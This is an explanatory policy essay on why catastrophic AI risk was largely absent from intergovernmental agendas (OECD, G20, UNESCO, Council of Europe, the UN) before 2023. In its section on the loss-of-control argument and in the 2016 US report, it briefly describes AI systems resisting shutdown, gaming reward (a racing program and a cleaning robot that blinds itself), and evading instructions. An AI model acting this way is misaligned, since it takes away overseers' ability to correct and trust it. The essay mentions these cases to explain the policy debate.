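# Why catastrophic AI risk stayed off intergovernmental agendas before 2023

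## AI diplomacy from 2016 to 2022 and the warnings made alongside it

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of diplomacy in about 2016. Over the next six years, governments agreed on ethical principles for AI at the OECD (a policy forum of mostly rich countries), the G20 and UNESCO. They also founded a partnership to study AI, did preparatory work for a treaty on it, and debated its use in weapons in Geneva. Most of what they produced in this "principles era" was voluntary, and most of it dealt with discrimination, privacy, transparency, jobs and growth.

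During the same years, a number of scientists and philosophers were warning that AI might kill everyone or pass permanently out of human control. Newspapers had published such warnings since 2014, some of them from famous people. The warnings had almost no effect on the negotiations until 2023, when they were raised within a few months at the UN Security Council and at a summit that governments held to discuss them.

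### What the terms cover

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. Such harm could come from misuse, such as someone using an AI system to design a pathogen, or from an accident, in which a system fails in a way that nobody intended. It could also come from loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems whose actions matter greatly. A trading program that its owners cannot stop for ten minutes is out of control in the everyday sense, but the stakes are too small for it to count here.

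General AI, or AGI, is a hypothetical or future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The systems officials dealt with in this period were far narrower. They recognised faces, scored loan applications, translated text or chose what appeared in a news feed. Superintelligence is a step beyond general AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest." Most arguments about loss of control assume general AI or something beyond it, but even a fairly narrow system, such as a tool for biological design, could do great damage if misused.

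Extinction also differs from lesser catastrophes because it leaves nobody to rebuild, whereas even a war or pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would leave survivors who could. The term "existential risk" covers extinction and outcomes that are about as final, such as a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and "comparable scale" in the definition above includes those outcomes too. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might kill thousands but would still fall well short of that scale. A government whose official documents discuss AI-enabled terrorism or the failure of a hospital's software may therefore not have considered extinction at all.

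### Where governments discussed AI

Seven venues or instruments account for most of the diplomacy of the period.

| Venue or instrument | Date | Membership | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 statements | From 2016 | Seven large democracies and the EU | Political declarations | AI research, innovation, "human-centred" AI |
| OECD Principles | May 2019 | 36 members and 6 partner countries | Not binding | Trustworthy AI; national policy on research, skills and growth |
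| G20 Principles | June 2019 | G20 members, including the US and China | Not binding | Drawn from the OECD's principles |
| Global Partnership on AI | June 2020 | 15 founding members, including the EU | None; a forum for experts | Responsible AI, data, work, commercial use |
| UNESCO Recommendation | November 2021 | 193 states | Voluntary | Ethics of AI within UNESCO's fields |
| Council of Europe committee | 2019–2021 | 47 member states, with observers | Preparation for a binding treaty | Human rights, democracy, rule of law |
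| UN talks on autonomous weapons | From 2014 | Parties to a 1981 weapons convention | Guiding principles, not binding | Weapons that select and attack targets on their own |

The G7 took up AI in 2016, when Japan, which held the presidency, used an April meeting of communications ministers at Takamatsu to propose common principles for AI research and development. Canada and France then planned an international panel of experts on AI. According to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a repost of the official announcement, the two governments announced the panel before the 2018 G7 summit and published its mandate that December; G7 leaders acknowledged the plan at Biarritz in August 2019 under its new name, the Global Partnership on AI; and G7 science ministers agreed in May 2020 to launch it. The *Joint statement from founding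 members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave the partnership four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and set its experts the short-term task of finding uses for AI against COVID-19.

The OECD's text was the most influential of the period. Its staff had been working on AI policy since 2016, and the organisation assembled more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the result on 22 May 2019 as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It consists of five principles and five recommendations for national policy. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to one are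 expected to do their best to carry it out. The OECD (2019) noted that its earlier non-binding texts, such as those on privacy, had become the basis for many national laws.

The United States was among the 42 signatories but China was not, as Agence Europe noted in *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). On 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks later, trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019), which includes China, met in Tsukuba, Japan, and annexed to their joint statement a set of non-binding principles drawn from the OECD's.

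That annex is also useful because it preserves the 2019 wording, which the OECD has since revised. In May 2024 the OECD added a clause calling for mechanisms by which people can override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This looks like a response to the problem of control, and a reader who mistook the current text for the original would wrongly conclude that governments had written down that concern in 2019. The 2019 text goes no further in that direction than a general requirement that systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk" and a call for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination".

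UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had the widest reach. *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UN News, 2021) described UNESCO's recommendation as the first global framework of norms for AI. The United States had left the agency at the end of 2018 and took no part in the adoption. UNESCO (2021) recommended that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", and confined the text to ethical issues within its mandate, which does not include arms control or international security.

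Only one of the efforts in the table was heading towards binding law on AI in general. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union, set up a committee in 2019 to find out whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. *CAHAI*, the Council's page on the committee, lists representatives of all 47 member states and of six observers, including the United States, Japan and Canada. The committee adopted a feasibility study in December 2020 and a set of possible elements for a legal framework a year later, then handed over to a successor. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Albania became its twenty-first signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Throughout, the work has dealt with AI as it affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

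The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, the oldest of the seven, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. Intergovernmental discussion began in 2014 and the formal expert group started work in 2017, according to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. States adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2021 the group met for 20 days but adopted no substantive report, according to *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Delegates in Geneva discussed human control at length, but they meant a commander's control over a weapon's choice of target, not whether humanity could keep control of machines more capable than itself.

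Much of the world took no part in most of this diplomacy. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven prominent initiatives outside the United Nations and found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, were party to none of them and seven were party to all. The sample includes initiatives from after 2022, so the figures do not describe this period exactly, but the OECD, the G7 and the Global Partnership were small groups from the start.

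### The warnings

The two best-known warnings appeared in 2014, before most of these venues had begun work on AI. Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines might come to exceed human abilities and why people might then fail to control them. The same year, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a short newspaper article. Brookings quotes its central claim, that the effects of AI would depend in the near term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could control it "at all."

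*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, recalls Stephen Hawking's 2014 remark that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". It also notes that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, was puzzled that others were not more afraid. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who were among those who took the prospect of such AI most seriously, founded OpenAI in 2015 with the declared aim of building general AI for the benefit of humanity.

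Three small institutes gave researchers a more permanent place to study catastrophic AI risk. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge followed in 2012, and in 2014 Tegmark and others started the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area.

Officials were focused on other problems. In Britain, where two of the three institutes were, a House of Commons committee reported on robotics and AI in October 2016, and its main concern was bias. Ritchie and colleagues describe a split that lasted for years, in which the emerging safety movement focused on severe harms from future systems while legislators and regulators dealt with unfair outcomes from existing ones.

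The argument for loss of control starts from the assumption that developers build general AI. Such a system could do AI research and help build a better successor, which could build a better one still, a possibility the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Machines might in this way come to exceed people by a wide margin, perhaps quickly. Developers must give a system some objective, and objectives are hard to state correctly. One program trained to collect points in a computer race learned to circle the course picking up points and ignored the finish line. A capable planner will do better at almost any objective if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing its instructions. In Bostrom's well-known example, a machine told to make paper clips has a reason to resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't make paper clips while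 it is off. If it can also out-plan and out-persuade the people in charge of it, they may discover the mistake too late to correct it, even if the machine is neither malicious nor conscious. The argument assumes that such machines can be built, that their objectives come out at least somewhat wrong, and that nobody finds a reliable method of control beforehand.

Sceptics mostly argued that general AI was too distant to plan for. According to a Brookings commentary, the AI researcher Andrew Ng in 2015 compared fear of such machines to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Nobody knew how to build general AI, and the field had a long record of promising too much, a point that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was still making in 2024. On this view, rules written for a machine of unknown design would probably be wrong, and working on them would take time away from helping people whom existing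 systems were already harming. Many sceptics added that AI systems are tools with no purposes beyond those that developers build into them, so a faulty objective is an engineering defect that can be fixed during development. The claim that general AI is remote is a forecast, which can go out of date. Even if AI systems are only tools, a powerful one with a badly specified task can do damage without any will of its own, as Brookings concedes in the same commentary despite its scepticism about the urgency.

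### The change in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments" and gave loss of control of civilisation as one reason. In May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July. In October the United Nations formed the UN AI Advisory Body, which the Secretary-General had proposed in 2020. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By Ritchie and colleagues' count, 27 countries attended. Both the United States and China signed the summit's declaration.

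## What counts as being on the agenda, and how absent the risk was

Newspapers can carry a warning for years without any government taking it up, and political scientists distinguish between public and official attention. *Participation in American Politics* (1972), by Roger Cobb and Charles Elder, distinguishes the public agenda from an institution's agenda. They place an issue on the public agenda when many people have heard of it, many of them want something done about it, and they regard it as a proper matter for government. They place it on an institution's agenda when the people with authority there are actively and seriously considering it. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) further divides the official side. Kingdon's governmental agenda is the list of subjects to which officials and the people around them are paying serious attention at a given time.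 His decision agenda is a shorter list within it, of subjects about to be decided.

By 2015 a great many people had heard that AI might be dangerous to humanity, because Hawking, Musk and Gates had said so in public. It is much less clear that the public wanted anything done about the risk or saw it as a matter for governments. The risk was therefore perhaps only partly on the public agenda when diplomats began work on AI.

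Kingdon studied Washington, where an agenda mostly means who is thinking about which subjects. International bodies also have formal agendas, which are numbered lists of items that states adopt at the start of a session. This makes it possible to rank the ways a subject can come before governments, roughly by how much agreement each requires.

| Step | What happens | Whose agreement it takes | Rough equivalent in Kingdon |
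|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Side event | A mission or agency holds a talk alongside an official meeting | One sponsor | None |
| 2. Secretariat's report | International officials mention the subject in a document for member states | The head of the organisation | Edge of the governmental agenda |
| 3. Formal agenda item | States list the subject for discussion under its own name | The members, usually by consensus | Governmental agenda |
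| 4. Negotiated text | States agree words about it | The members, line by line | Decision agenda |
| 5. Mandate | A body gets staff or money to work on it | The members, including those who pay | Decision agenda |

An intergovernmental agenda consists of matters that states formally take up, so it begins at step three of this scale. Autonomous weapons moved most of the way up the scale within six years. Christof Heyns, an independent expert, reported on them to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. The Geneva talks followed and had produced guiding principles by 2019. The steps do not always happen in order. States gave the expert group its mandate before they agreed on the principles, and a secretariat sometimes funds a programme that states have never debated.

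The scale has to apply to catastrophic risk rather than to AI in general. A negotiated text on AI and discrimination puts AI at step four but does not move extinction risk up the scale.

### Measuring the absence

The most direct measure is a count by Boyd and Wilson (2020). For *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, they searched the UN Digital Library, the organisation's public archive, for discussion of threats to human civilisation or survival, and found 97 mentions of existential risks. Nuclear war accounted for 67 (69 per cent). That leaves at most 30, a tiny number for an archive of that size, for AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering, supervolcanoes and everything else, including existential risk as a general category. Boyd and Wilson called the coverage of all these scant.

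A count of mentions can overstate attention to the risk, because speakers often use "existential" to mean no more than "very serious". It can also miss real concern, since a delegate who worries about machines slipping out of human control may never use the word. The UN's archive is the wrong place to look for what ministers said at the OECD or the G7, and it misses most of what people say at side events. An article published in November 2020 also cannot cover the last two years of the principles era.

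Word counts can also miss practical work on a risk, as Boyd and Wilson recognized. *Existential Risk*, a commentary on their article by risk consultants, quotes their advice to "move beyond the statistics of rhetoric" and look at what people are actually doing. A word count would make asteroids, for example, look more neglected than they are. Few heads of state talk about them, but the UN's committee on outer space is connected to both an international asteroid warning network and a group that plans space missions to deflect asteroids.

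The description of the asteroid arrangements comes from *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), which counts institutions instead of words. Rhodes and Kemp did the mapping in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation. For each hazard that could plausibly kill a tenth or more of the world's population, they listed the treaties, organisations and expert networks that dealt with it. Under AI they considered cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and "high-level machine intelligence", a term close in meaning to general AI. For cyberwarfare they found a non-binding legal manual that only NATO members had endorsed and an agreement among six states. Autonomous weapons fell within the scope of the Geneva convention, but its members had not regulated them. Rhodes and Kemp concluded that the development of high-level machine intelligence "is ungoverned" and that no part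 of international law covered it directly.

Rhodes and Kemp did find plenty of other international activity on AI. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had held an annual summit on beneficial uses of AI since 2017. The International Organization for Standardization had a committee on AI standards, and the heads of the UN's agencies had ordered a joint strategy. In their judgement, none of this addressed the catastrophic uses. Companies and researchers were left to deal with those on their own, and not all of them were trying. A 2017 survey identified 45 projects on such systems, of which only 15 were directly involved in safety research.

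Both measures come from people who wanted governments to do more, and so had a reason to find neglect. Rhodes and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Boyd and Wilson wrote their article to urge UN members to act. But one treaty clause or agenda item would refute a claim of this sort, and no one seems to have produced either. UN speakers have had little to cite since. In a speech that CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, the speaker looked for "entry points" in what states had already agreed on AI, and began with the principles on autonomous weapons and UNESCO's recommendation on ethics.

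Interviews from before 2023 suggest that some officials had heard of catastrophic AI risk. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020 about dangers from technology over the next 50 to 100 years. All of them worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, some as civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others in companies and civil society. Many doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a global catastrophe. One interviewee who wrote AI policy was "not sure" what the response would be if AI rapidly developed powerful and perhaps malign capabilities. Several thought that governments would build something better only after a disaster.

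Sixteen people found through the researchers' contacts, and then through those people's contacts, cannot represent the diplomatic world. They were also answering a question rather than raising the subject themselves at work. Still, at least a few people in or near government could discuss it sensibly in 2020, when it was on no formal agenda.

### The exceptions, placed on the scale

The earliest exception came six months before the G7's ministers met at Takamatsu. On 7 October 2015, during the General Assembly, Georgia's mission and UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice, held a side event at UN headquarters that included a briefing on AI and robotics. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) puts attendance at 130 people from more than 65 countries. They had come mainly for the other topic, plans for managing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Georgia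 had been the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's help and wanted to share its experience.

Bostrom and Tegmark, two of the best-known people in the risk community, spoke at that event (Beridze, 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations*, slides by a senior adviser at UNICRI). According to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), Bostrom told the audience that "all the really big existential risks" came from human activity and that most of the plausible threats involved technologies still to come.

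UNICRI's own write-up names neither man and does not mention extinction. It describes AI as a technology that might appeal to terrorists, mainly because autonomous machines could deliver chemical or nuclear material. That worry is reasonable but much smaller than Bostrom's, and it fell within UNICRI's remit as a crime and justice institute.

The UN's work on AI grew after the meeting, though not necessarily because of it. UNICRI had launched a programme on AI and robotics in 2015, and by November 2016 Beridze was presenting a centre for it in The Hague. His talk included a slide headed "An Existential Risk?", which came after slides about drones over nuclear plants and on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. The rest of the talk was about balancing risks with benefits and helping to meet the UN's development goals. AI now had a programme and a base inside the UN system, which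 is step five, but catastrophic AI risk was still at step one.

The risk got a little further in 2020, when *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord, 2020) appeared as a signed piece in that year's Human Development Report, which the UN Development Programme commissions as an independent publication. In a book that came out the same year, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten, higher than for any other single risk. The piece belongs at the bottom of step two because a guest author's words commit the organisation to less than its own would. It counts more as a mention of existential risk than of AI, since the report's theme was the strain people put on the planet.

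Ord also contributed to the period's most important UN document on the subject, *Our Common Agenda* (2021). According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, UN officials consulted him as an outside expert, and he urged international institutions to start addressing risks worse than COVID-19, including existential ones. Secretary-General António Guterres followed this advice in the report, telling member states that some risks "are even existential" and recalling that nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction. He proposed an effort to define such risks, a report on global risks every five years, and an "Emergency Platform" to bring leaders together in a major crisis.

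None of those paragraphs mentions AI. Guterres attributed the growing likelihood of extreme risks to technological advance, climate change and diseases that pass from animals to people. He then listed what might come next: another pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster, or something quite different, such as technology "gone awry" because it lacked rules. AI fits under the last item, but readers have to infer that.

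He dealt with AI elsewhere. In a passage on the internet, he suggested that a proposed Global Digital Compact might promote regulation of AI so that it is "aligned with shared global values". He very probably meant "aligned" in the ordinary sense, not the AI researcher's sense of making a machine pursue the aims its builders intended. The neighbouring proposals support this reading, since they are about connecting people who are offline, giving people a say over their data, and holding someone accountable for discrimination and misleading content. Under peace and security, he also asked for limits on autonomous weapons.

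Guterres wanted the new crisis machinery to be "agnostic" about the type of crisis, so he had no need to name AI, but he did name half a dozen other dangers. The plan for the Summit of the Future, where leaders were to discuss these issues, also put digital technology and major risks on separate tracks. A diplomat could have prepared properly for either track without connecting AI with extinction.

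Procedurally, *Our Common Agenda* is at step two. It went to the General Assembly under item 128(a), "Strengthening of the United Nations system", so even existential risk in general had no agenda item of its own. Every proposal in the report still needed the agreement of member states.

The European Parliament produced the only known text in which politicians wrote the risk down and then took it out. The Parliament is an elected assembly, not a meeting of governments, so its texts are only loosely comparable with step four, but they do go through drafts, amendments and votes. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a report on civil law rules for robotics. She wrote in the preamble that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that if people were not prepared, this could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps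 its ability "to ensure the survival of the species".

The Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017 by 396 votes to 123. The resolution kept the observation that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity, though now only "in the long-term", and dropped everything about control and survival. Comparing the two versions does not show why. Members may have thought the passage silly, too speculative for a text about liability, or just too long. Most of the public argument was about Delvaux's suggestion that the most advanced robots might one day have a legal status as "electronic persons".

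Two other official documents from the period touch on the risk. A 2016 US government report advised against letting it shape current policy, and the EU's expert group on AI referred to it in a 2019 footnote. The report was national and the expert group was advisory, so neither document changes the result. Up to the end of 2022, catastrophic AI risk seems never to have got past step two in an intergovernmental body, and it got that far only on a generous definition of a mention.

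### Britain in 2021

Britain is hard to classify because its government said in the National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning general AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Ministers endorsed the strategy, under which the Office for AI was to coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term safety. Officials were also to consult defence, national security and leading researchers on what the public sector could do to reduce catastrophic risks. By Kingdon's definition, the subject was arguably on the governmental agenda of a G7 country more than two years before the Bletchley Park summit.

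The strategy was a national document, however, so its place on the scale depends on whether Britain raised the concern abroad, which it was certainly in a position to do. Britain held the presidency of the G7 until the end of 2021. It belonged to the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, and it was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, in which the strategy promised to invest to shape AI governance around British values and priorities. UNESCO adopted its recommendation only two months later, so it was probably too late to add a new subject there, but the Global Partnership and the Council of Europe continued their work through 2022.

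Britain seems not to have raised non-aligned general AI in any agenda item, formal proposal or adopted text in these bodies before 2023. This is fairly weak evidence that it never raised the subject, because its diplomats may have mentioned it in private conversations that left no public record. The nearest thing to a British statement at the United Nations came in September 2019, before the strategy, when the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators".

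The government may not have been strongly committed at home either. In July 2022 it published its plans for regulating AI and asked regulators to concentrate on real, identifiable risks rather than hypothetical ones. The 2021 sentence may have been the settled view of a government that chose not to press it on others, in which case official disbelief can't be the whole reason for the silence abroad. Or it may have been the work of a few well-placed officials that most of their colleagues never noticed, in which case Britain is much less of an exception than it looks. Either way, I. J. Good's old argument about machines that build better machines had reached a cabinet-approved document.

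### How to explain something that did not happen

Most topics are absent from most intergovernmental agendas, so an absence needs explaining only when there was reason to expect the topic to appear. There was reason to expect catastrophic AI risk to appear because the warnings were public, several bodies were already discussing AI, and governments had discussed other remote catastrophes.

The philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative, so a good answer has to pick out a difference between the two cases. Here, one can ask why diplomats took up the ethics of AI rather than its catastrophic risks, why they made arrangements for asteroids but not for general AI, or why they acted in 2023 and not in 2020. An explanation may answer one of these questions well and another badly. For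 example, if officials avoid unlikely disasters, that could help explain why they took up AI ethics instead, but not why they made arrangements for asteroids.

A subject can also be missing from an agenda for more than one reason. Perhaps nobody proposed it, or perhaps somebody did and others kept it out. In the 1960s, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz called the second case a "nondecision" and regarded it as an exercise of power. The European Parliament's drafts record an example. Where no draft is public, outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart and may assume whichever explanation they already believe.

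What can be done is to hold each proposed explanation against the same four facts:

1. Up to 2022, intergovernmental bodies almost entirely ignored catastrophic AI risk, and none appears to have given it an agenda item, a negotiated text or a mandate.
2. There were exceptions: the New York side event, the UN publications of 2020 and 2021, the European Parliament's draft and the British strategy.
3. The change came in 2023, within a few months, after almost a decade of public warnings.
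4. Official attention fell away in 2025 and came back in 2026.

The near-absence of the risk from agendas is the weakest test of the explanations, because people devised them to account for it and nearly all of them do. The exceptions are a harder test. Georgia arranged a meeting on the subject at UN headquarters and a British government discussed it in print, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that no official could have raised it at all.

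The timing is even harder to explain, because something that stayed the same from 2016 to 2023 cannot by itself explain why governments changed course in 2023. The structure of the United Nations and the habits of diplomats, for example, were much the same in both years. Such constants can still be part of the explanation, as obstacles that something new overcame, but then the explanation has to include what that was.

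The fall and return of attention is probably the best test of the four because it came last. Most of the explanations were circulating before 2025, so they could not have been adjusted to fit it. If governments ignored the risk because they had not yet understood it, attention should have stayed high once they had. If governments respond to whatever has most recently frightened them, attention should rise and fall with events.

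Several causes may each have been enough to keep catastrophic AI risk off intergovernmental agendas, in which case removing any one of them in, say, 2018 would not have put it on those agendas. So evidence that officials feared ridicule, for instance, would not show that they would have acted without that fear.

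## The argument that the risk was too speculative to act on

One explanation is that officials considered catastrophic AI risk and decided it was too remote to act on. The clearest official statement of this view is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, near the end of the Obama administration, by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government.

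Its officials understood the worry. They described AI systems that design better AI systems until people are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst." They had held five public workshops, including one on safety and control, and received 161 written responses to a consultation. They also quoted at length from a technical paper about a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so might disable its own vision.

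Their case for setting the worry aside has three premises, of which they left the last unstated:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the meantime, the government should follow almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears are justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on longer-term ones.
3. A danger so distant and uncertain does not justify much action of its own today.

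The council concluded that concerns about superintelligent general AI should have "little impact on current policy". But it still wanted research on long-term capabilities, and it asked its AI subcommittee to watch for milestones toward general AI and report regularly to senior officials.

President Obama made much the same argument in an interview with *Wired*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that worked on controlling general AI, collected his remarks in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Obama thought general AI was still a fairly long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI approaching, perhaps over three or five decades, so that a later generation could "see it coming and figure it out."

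The view outlasted his administration. In June 2018 Barbara Comstock, a Republican, called general AI "decades away" as she opened the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018). She thought losing control of machines sounded far-fetched but was worth discussing, and said her constituents cared more about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

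These were national officials, but the same priorities appear in American diplomacy. The council listed privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles and long-term employment trends as the AI topics that the State Department expected to matter internationally.

### Was general AI decades away?

The council attributed its forecast to a "current consensus" among private-sector experts. In the covering letter, two senior White House officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. Yet the council also cited a survey in which half of the respondents put the chance of general AI by 2040 at 50 per cent or more.

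Because 2040 was 24 years away in 2016, "at least decades" is just about compatible with a 50 per cent chance by 2040. But anyone who gives that estimate will normally put some of the 50 per cent before 2036. "Very unlikely" is accurate for the period before 2036 only if nearly all of the 50 per cent falls in the last four years.

The survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), covered four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents also put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. The council left that result out of its summary.

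Its footnotes did give good reasons to distrust dates of this kind. Expert opinion on the arrival of general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. One review had found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. These reasons apply as much to "at least decades" as to 2040, since both are forecasts more than ten years ahead.

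Still, the officials were reporting what the field's main societies had told them. In its response to the consultation, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that recent successes on narrow problems had given people the false impression that AI systems already had general, human-level intelligence. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that such systems were decades away and might never exist. An official who asked the recognised experts in 2016 would have concluded that the subject could wait.

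### Would the policies have been the same?

Whether fear of general AI should change what a government does depends partly on how soon the technology is expected. If it might arrive in five years, a government that feared it would take steps that a sceptical government would not. The council claimed that if it was decades away, the two governments would act alike for the time being.

The responses of the people most worried about the risk largely supported this view. MIRI recommended "against broad regulatory interventions" and asked for technical research instead. It later called the council's recommendations on general AI reasonable. Bostrom's institute in Oxford listed four research topics, such as how to stop a learning system from resisting interruption, and the Future of Life Institute wanted more research funding. Because the main advocates of these concerns were asking for research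 support, officials had little basis for inferring a separate policy from them.

Even so, at least three measures would have been worth more to a government that took the fears seriously. One is monitoring who has the most computing power, on the theory that the most capable systems will need a lot of it. A government worried only about harms such as biased loan decisions would have no reason to do this. The National Science and Technology Council did want to monitor progress, but it relied on companies to keep the government informed, while noting that competition might make them more secretive.

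Incident reporting is another example. The council praised commercial aviation for sharing incident data across the industry and wanted the Department of Transportation to encourage more sharing of vehicle data, but it proposed nothing similar for AI laboratories. Someone worried about loss of control would especially want to hear about a laboratory system that evaded its instructions, even if it hurt no one. But without any harm, consumers would have nothing to complain about and ordinary regulators would have no reason to ask.

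The third is evaluation capacity, meaning government staff who can test the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities. Hiring them and developing the tests takes time, so a government that waits for the danger to become clear will start late. Diplomacy has the same problem. The Council of Europe took about five years to go from its first AI committee to a convention that states could sign.

The council's claim of "almost exactly the same" isn't absurd, because none of these measures was expensive and all of them also have ordinary uses. But the exceptions covered by "almost" are the measures that would have shown governments whether they still had decades.

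Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, later critics of the risk, argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that rules aimed at extinction would differ from rules aimed at existing harms and could interfere with them. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might reduce the danger of a rogue system but make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They agree with the council that present harms should come first, but for nearly the opposite reason, because they think governments have to choose between preventing extinction and reducing existing harms.

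### How governments treat other unlikely disasters

Governments prepare for many events that they consider very unlikely. After the 1953 flood, the Dutch designed the sea defences of their most populous provinces for a storm expected about once in 10,000 years. States have also prepared for asteroid impacts. The council itself held self-driving cars to a demanding standard. It pointed out that American roads had about one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so the software would have to handle many very rare situations.

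Governments often act on low-probability risks, such as floods and asteroid impacts. For these, engineers or astronomers can work out rough odds from records and models, and they know what would help, such as a higher dyke. AI was different because in 2016 nobody could defend an estimate of the odds of a catastrophe, and nobody knew what would help prevent one.

### Low probability, unknown probability and absence of evidence

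People who call a risk speculative may mean that its probability is low, that its probability is unknown, or that there is no evidence for it. A low probability is a small but well-founded estimate, like the yearly chance of a very high storm surge. A probability is unknown when nobody has a reliable way to estimate it, so it could be small or large. Absence of evidence means that nobody has observed the danger, which is reassuring only if people would have observed it by now if it were real.

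The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told a 2016 consultation that officials should avoid alarming language "in the absence of any quantifiable risk". But a risk that nobody can quantify is not necessarily small. The lack of incidents was also little evidence of safety, because even people who feared general AI agreed that it didn't exist yet and so expected no incidents from it.

The size of the risk is still best described as unknown. In a September 2026 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, said that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times Australia). Others are more confident, including an OpenAI researcher who reportedly put the risk at 70 per cent within three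 years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

Even when the chance of an enormous loss is known, a small chance may or may not justify spending to prevent it. Suppose a disaster would kill all 8 billion people and a programme to prevent it costs $1 billion.

| Chance of the disaster | Share of that chance the programme removes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
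|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8 | $125 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | $12.5 billion |

In 2016, US agencies generally considered a safety measure worthwhile if it cost no more than about $10 million per life saved. By that standard, the programme is a bargain if it removes a hundredth of a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and a waste of money in the other two cases. The loss is the same in all three cases, so the decision depends on how likely the disaster is and whether the programme works. Nobody knew either for AI in 2016.

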